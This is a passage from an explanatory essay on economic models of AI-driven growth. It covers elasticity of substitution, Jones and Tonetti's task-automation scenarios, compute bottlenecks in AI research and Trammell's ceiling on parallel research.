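Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.3. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so unlimited free software would raise output by only 0.9%. If machines became infinitely productive at all cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy, output would rise by 19% (18% in their draft). Even if such work made up 95% of the economy, output would rise only 3.6-fold. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports a more recent calculation by Jones, in which AI takes over half of all inputs and output again rises by 19%. The formula gives that result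 for σ = 0.2.

Everyday computer use provides evidence that σ is below 1. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as computers had in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive. Computers invert matrices almost instantly, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share of spending should have risen sharply as its price plummeted. Jones's slides for a May 2026 talk of the same title show that computing's share of American output has never risen far above 4% since 1985.

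### Jones and Tonetti's two futures

In Jones and Tonetti's model, either a person or a machine can do each task, and firms switch to a machine once it is cheaper. Firms gain only after the switch, as machines improve faster than people, because the two cost the same when the switch happens. Jones and Tonetti estimate that in American private business, the productivity of machines at a given task has risen at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than that of people. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth between then and 2023 would not have happened.

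These estimates require a history of automation, which no statistical office collects. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list 100 or more essential tasks for each sector and to judge how far firms had automated each one in different years. By this measure, machines did 33% of tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic". If automation had advanced half as fast as it indicates, the minimum gap between machines and people would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

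The simulation of the future adds the idea production function with λ = 1 and φ = −2, close to the estimate of Bloom and colleagues. Research uses a fixed share of output. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output funds more research. People improve by only 0.5% a year at the tasks they keep.

In the first scenario, AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950. Growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13% higher than under constant growth. In the second scenario, machines throughout the economy improve as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

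The long run depends on those last tasks.

| Tasks that people still do in the end | If past patterns continue | If the whole economy is like computers |
|---|---|---|
| None after some date | explodes | explodes |
| A share that shrinks towards zero but never reaches it | growth rises towards 19% a year | explodes |
| 3% of tasks, for ever | growth falls to 0.5% a year | growth falls to 0.5% a year |

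In the first scenario, the three paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, so we could not tell from growth this century which row of the table applies.

These figures come from the March 2026 draft, which states that the numbers may change, and some already have. In the first scenario, the growth rates in Jones's May slides are about 0.1 percentage points higher. For the second, Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), which discusses a later draft with σ = 0.2, reports that growth reaches 13% by 2040 instead of almost 10%.

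### How fast automation has to be

When the share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero without reaching it, growth in Jones and Tonetti's model explodes if, approximately,

(0.5% + x/(1 − σ))/3% > 1.

Here x is the rate at which that share currently shrinks, 0.5% is how fast people improve, and 3% is the growth of total output. With σ = 0.3, growth explodes if x is above about 1.75% a year. x starts at 1.7% in the first scenario and 4% in the second.

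"Business as usual" is therefore just below the threshold for explosive growth, with the left side at 0.95 in the exact calculation. This matters less than it seems to, because an economy close to the threshold changes very slowly on either side of it. Even well above the threshold, bottlenecks delay the explosion. In the second scenario, where the left side is about 2.06, the simple blow-up formula gives 1/(1.06 × 4.2%), or about 22 years, but the simulated economy takes about 40 years.

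For their four-sector rule, Davidson and colleagues assumed that plentiful AI work could partly make up for scarce human work. They also considered the case where it can't, and found that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if task automation advances fast enough.

To see what "fast enough" means, suppose AI labour is unlimited, so only the tasks left to people hold research back. If φ is below 1, automation at a constant pace then gives only exponential growth, as in the model of Aghion and colleagues. Growth becomes explosive only if automation speeds up as technology advances.

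Suppose that the share left to people is proportional to A^(−μ). With λ = 1, growth explodes if

μ > (1 − σ) · β.

This is the same as Tadepalli's condition for capability. If r for AI software is 1.89, the highest central estimate in the previous section, β is 0.53, and each doubling of software quality has to remove at least 23% of the tasks still left to people. For the whole American economy, with a β of 3.1, each doubling of technology has to remove at least 78%.

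The two groups of economists disagree about how fast automation will be, not about whether bottlenecks can prevent an explosion. In Jones and Tonetti's second scenario, automation is fast enough to cause one. A century of data on past automation, such as tractors and spreadsheets, may be a poor guide to how fast it will be in the future.

### Objections to the slow scenario

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) observes that nothing in Jones and Tonetti's model is specific to AI. The model has a single stock of ideas, which improves machines at every task, so AI software cannot improve faster than everything else and speed up its own research. Inventors also cannot concentrate on the bottlenecks, although they would have strong reasons to, since the weakest links are scarce and therefore earn high returns, as Jones notes in his own slides.

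This second objection has force, but the remaining tasks may be ones that have already proved hard despite much effort. Jones gives the example of self-driving cars, which have taken more than twenty years since a 2005 competition held by DARPA, the American defence research agency.

The same critic doubts that λ and φ would stay fixed. φ could rise if AI helps scientists find and combine earlier work, and λ could rise if AI directs their efforts better. The critic also suggests adding digital workers to the model, whose number would grow with investment in AI rather than with population. That would relieve the shortage of labour, which is the main limit on growth in the model.

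Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people will probably do for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor predicts that by about 2030, AI and general-purpose robots will outperform people at any of these tasks that growth requires. Bayesian Investor argues that AI systems, unlike earlier machines, transfer what they learn from one task to another, and that Jones and Tonetti's data end too early to show the effect.

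If robots could do everything by 2030, the model would predict much faster growth. But the evidence for that date is mostly about cognitive tasks, such as the increasingly long software tasks that METR measures, and Bayesian Investor extends the trend to physical work. Bayesian Investor's claim that σ stops mattering once human labour is no longer the bottleneck is also too strong, because σ would then determine how much the next scarce input limits output. Bayesian Investor expects that input to be something like energy, and Conversable Economist adds land, natural resources and the slow pace of organisational and political change.

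### Can researchers replace computing power?

In AI research, automated researchers may have plenty of ideas, but they need computing power to test them. Cunningham and colleagues list computing power for experiments as a possible bottleneck, alongside human labour and the computing power for training and running models.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu suppose that research effort combines computing power for experiments with cognitive labour, and that AI can do all the labour. Better software then supplies more labour, but the stock of chips is fixed. The condition for explosive growth depends on σ, here the elasticity of substitution between the two inputs.

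| Elasticity of substitution | Condition | Threshold for φ if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| σ above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | 0 |
| σ = 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 | 0.5, if γ = 0.5 |
| σ below 1 | φ > 1 | 1 |

The exponent on computing power is γ. In the first row, labour can replace computing power, and the condition is the usual r > 1. In the last row, the fixed stock of chips limits research effort however many automated researchers there are, so the threshold for φ returns to 1, its value before automation. None of the central estimates for AI research implies a φ that high. Whitfill and Wu consider a φ above 1 fairly implausible, since it would mean that human researchers could cause an explosion without AI's help.

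They estimate σ from the choices of four companies, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024. When wages rise relative to the price of computation, a company that can easily replace people with computation will buy much more of it per employee. Their estimate of σ is 2.58, which puts AI research in the first row.

Whitfill and Wu also estimate σ using the number of experiments instead of raw computation, because useful tests of new ideas may have to grow as the largest models do. They divide a company's computing power for research by the amount needed to train a leading model, which gives the number of experiments the company can run at that scale. This method gives a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

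The same history can suggest either that computation can replace research labour or that it cannot, depending on whether the input is taken to be computation or full-scale experiments. Suppose, hypothetically, that wages double, the price of computation halves, and the largest training run uses ten times as much computation as before. Relative to labour, computation now costs a quarter as much, but a full-scale experiment costs 2.5 times as much. Suppose also that companies spend a growing share of their research budgets on computation. That growth is consistent with companies replacing labour with computation as it gets cheaper, but also with their spending more on experiments that have become more expensive because they cannot do without them.

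The data cannot show which view is right, partly because there are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had only one figure for how companies divide computing power between research and training, a ratio of 1 to 3 at OpenAI in 2024, and applied it to every company and year. This makes the number of full-scale experiments constant, so they warn that the second estimate in particular could be badly wrong. But if raw computation were the right measure, adding the size of training runs to the regression should not have changed the result, which in fact changed completely.

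Better algorithms would not remove this bottleneck. They reduce the computation an experiment needs, but they make the leading models more powerful in the same proportion, so the number of full-scale experiments stays the same. An improved ability to learn from small experiments would help more. If researchers could learn as much from a run a thousandth of the size, they could do a thousand times as many. Whitfill and Wu hold this ability constant, although skilled automated researchers might well improve it.

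### A ceiling on parallel research

Even with unlimited chips, some research has to happen in sequence. Because ideas are nonrival, a second team that makes the same discovery adds almost nothing, as Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. More researchers therefore help only if they can divide the work into different useful parts, do them at the same time and combine the results.

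The usual idea production function accounts for duplicated research with an exponent λ below 1, but it sets no limit on how fast technology can advance. With λ = 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers make progress ten times as fast, and a million times as many make it a thousand times as fast. Trammell argues that the speed of progress has a ceiling at any given moment. Suppose that λ is 1 up to a ceiling of 20 times today's research effort. Ten times as many researchers then make progress ten times as fast, which is faster than with λ = 0.5. But a hundred times as many make it only 20 times as fast, and so do a million times as many. An economist who estimated λ from the first tenfold increase would see no sign of the ceiling.

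Romer's 1986 model also capped the growth of knowledge, but at a fixed level. In Trammell's model, the cap rises with what he calls parallelization technology, meaning the tools for dividing, coordinating and combining research. Examples include a precise simulator of a production line, which would let engineers test many changes at once instead of one after another, and Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project.

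Effective research is whichever is smaller, the research effort available or the amount that this technology can absorb. Trammell distinguishes three cases:

- If the ceiling rises at least as fast as research effort, it makes no difference, and the usual condition for an explosion applies.
- If it rises more slowly than research effort but faster than the technological frontier, growth still explodes, but later.
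- If it rises only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but growth does not keep accelerating.

In a simplified numerical example of these cases, research effort is proportional to software quality, A, and the ceiling is proportional to A^p. The example uses φ = 0.5 and λ = 1, so r is 2, and assumes that software quality is growing 2.5-fold a year when the ceiling starts to matter.

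| How fast the ceiling rises | Result |
|---|---|
| p = 1 or more | infinite after 2.2 years |
| p = 0.75 | infinite after 4.4 years |
| p = 0.5 | 2.5-fold growth a year for ever |
| p = 0.25 | growth fades |

In this version, growth explodes if p is above β. Constant growth again needs an exact value, but now of p instead of φ.

Existing estimates of r are still useful because if r is below 1, software progress on fixed inputs does not explode, with or without a ceiling. If r is above 1, the outcome also depends on p, which hardly anyone has studied. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than a shortage of ways to use them, so historical data would reveal little about the ceiling. He still expects automated research to cause a technological explosion, but thinks the usual evidence for one is incomplete, especially about its timing.

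Trammell attributes the ceiling in AI research to two causes. First, some computations in a training run must wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more runs at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, shortens each run. Second, researchers have to learn from each other's results and avoid repeating each other's work. Copies of an AI model should do this more easily than people, because they can start with the same knowledge and share complete records of their experiments. Trammell expects this advantage to raise the ceiling a lot, but only once.

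Identical copies also tend to have the same blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. There are already signs of this in science. Bazzichi and colleagues cite a study of papers from 1980 to 2025, which found that natural scientists who adopted AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of topics narrowed by 4.6%. Developers could eventually train AI researchers to differ from each other more than people do, but current AI researchers differ much less.

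Trammell proposes an experiment to measure the ceiling on parallel research. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making NanoGPT, a small open-source language model, cheaper to train. They would compare the groups' progress over a fixed period to find the point at which extra agents mostly duplicate work or get in each other's way. They would then improve the agents' coordination tools and see how far that point moves.

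The experiment has to separate the limits of parallel work from the growing difficulty of the problem. A larger group that advances further runs into harder problems, so its progress per agent would fall even if the agents worked together perfectly. The experiment could address this by comparing how long groups of different sizes take to reach the same small improvement, because they would all face the same difficulty. NanoGPT trains far faster than the largest models, so the results would depend more on how well agents coordinate than on how long they must wait for experiments.
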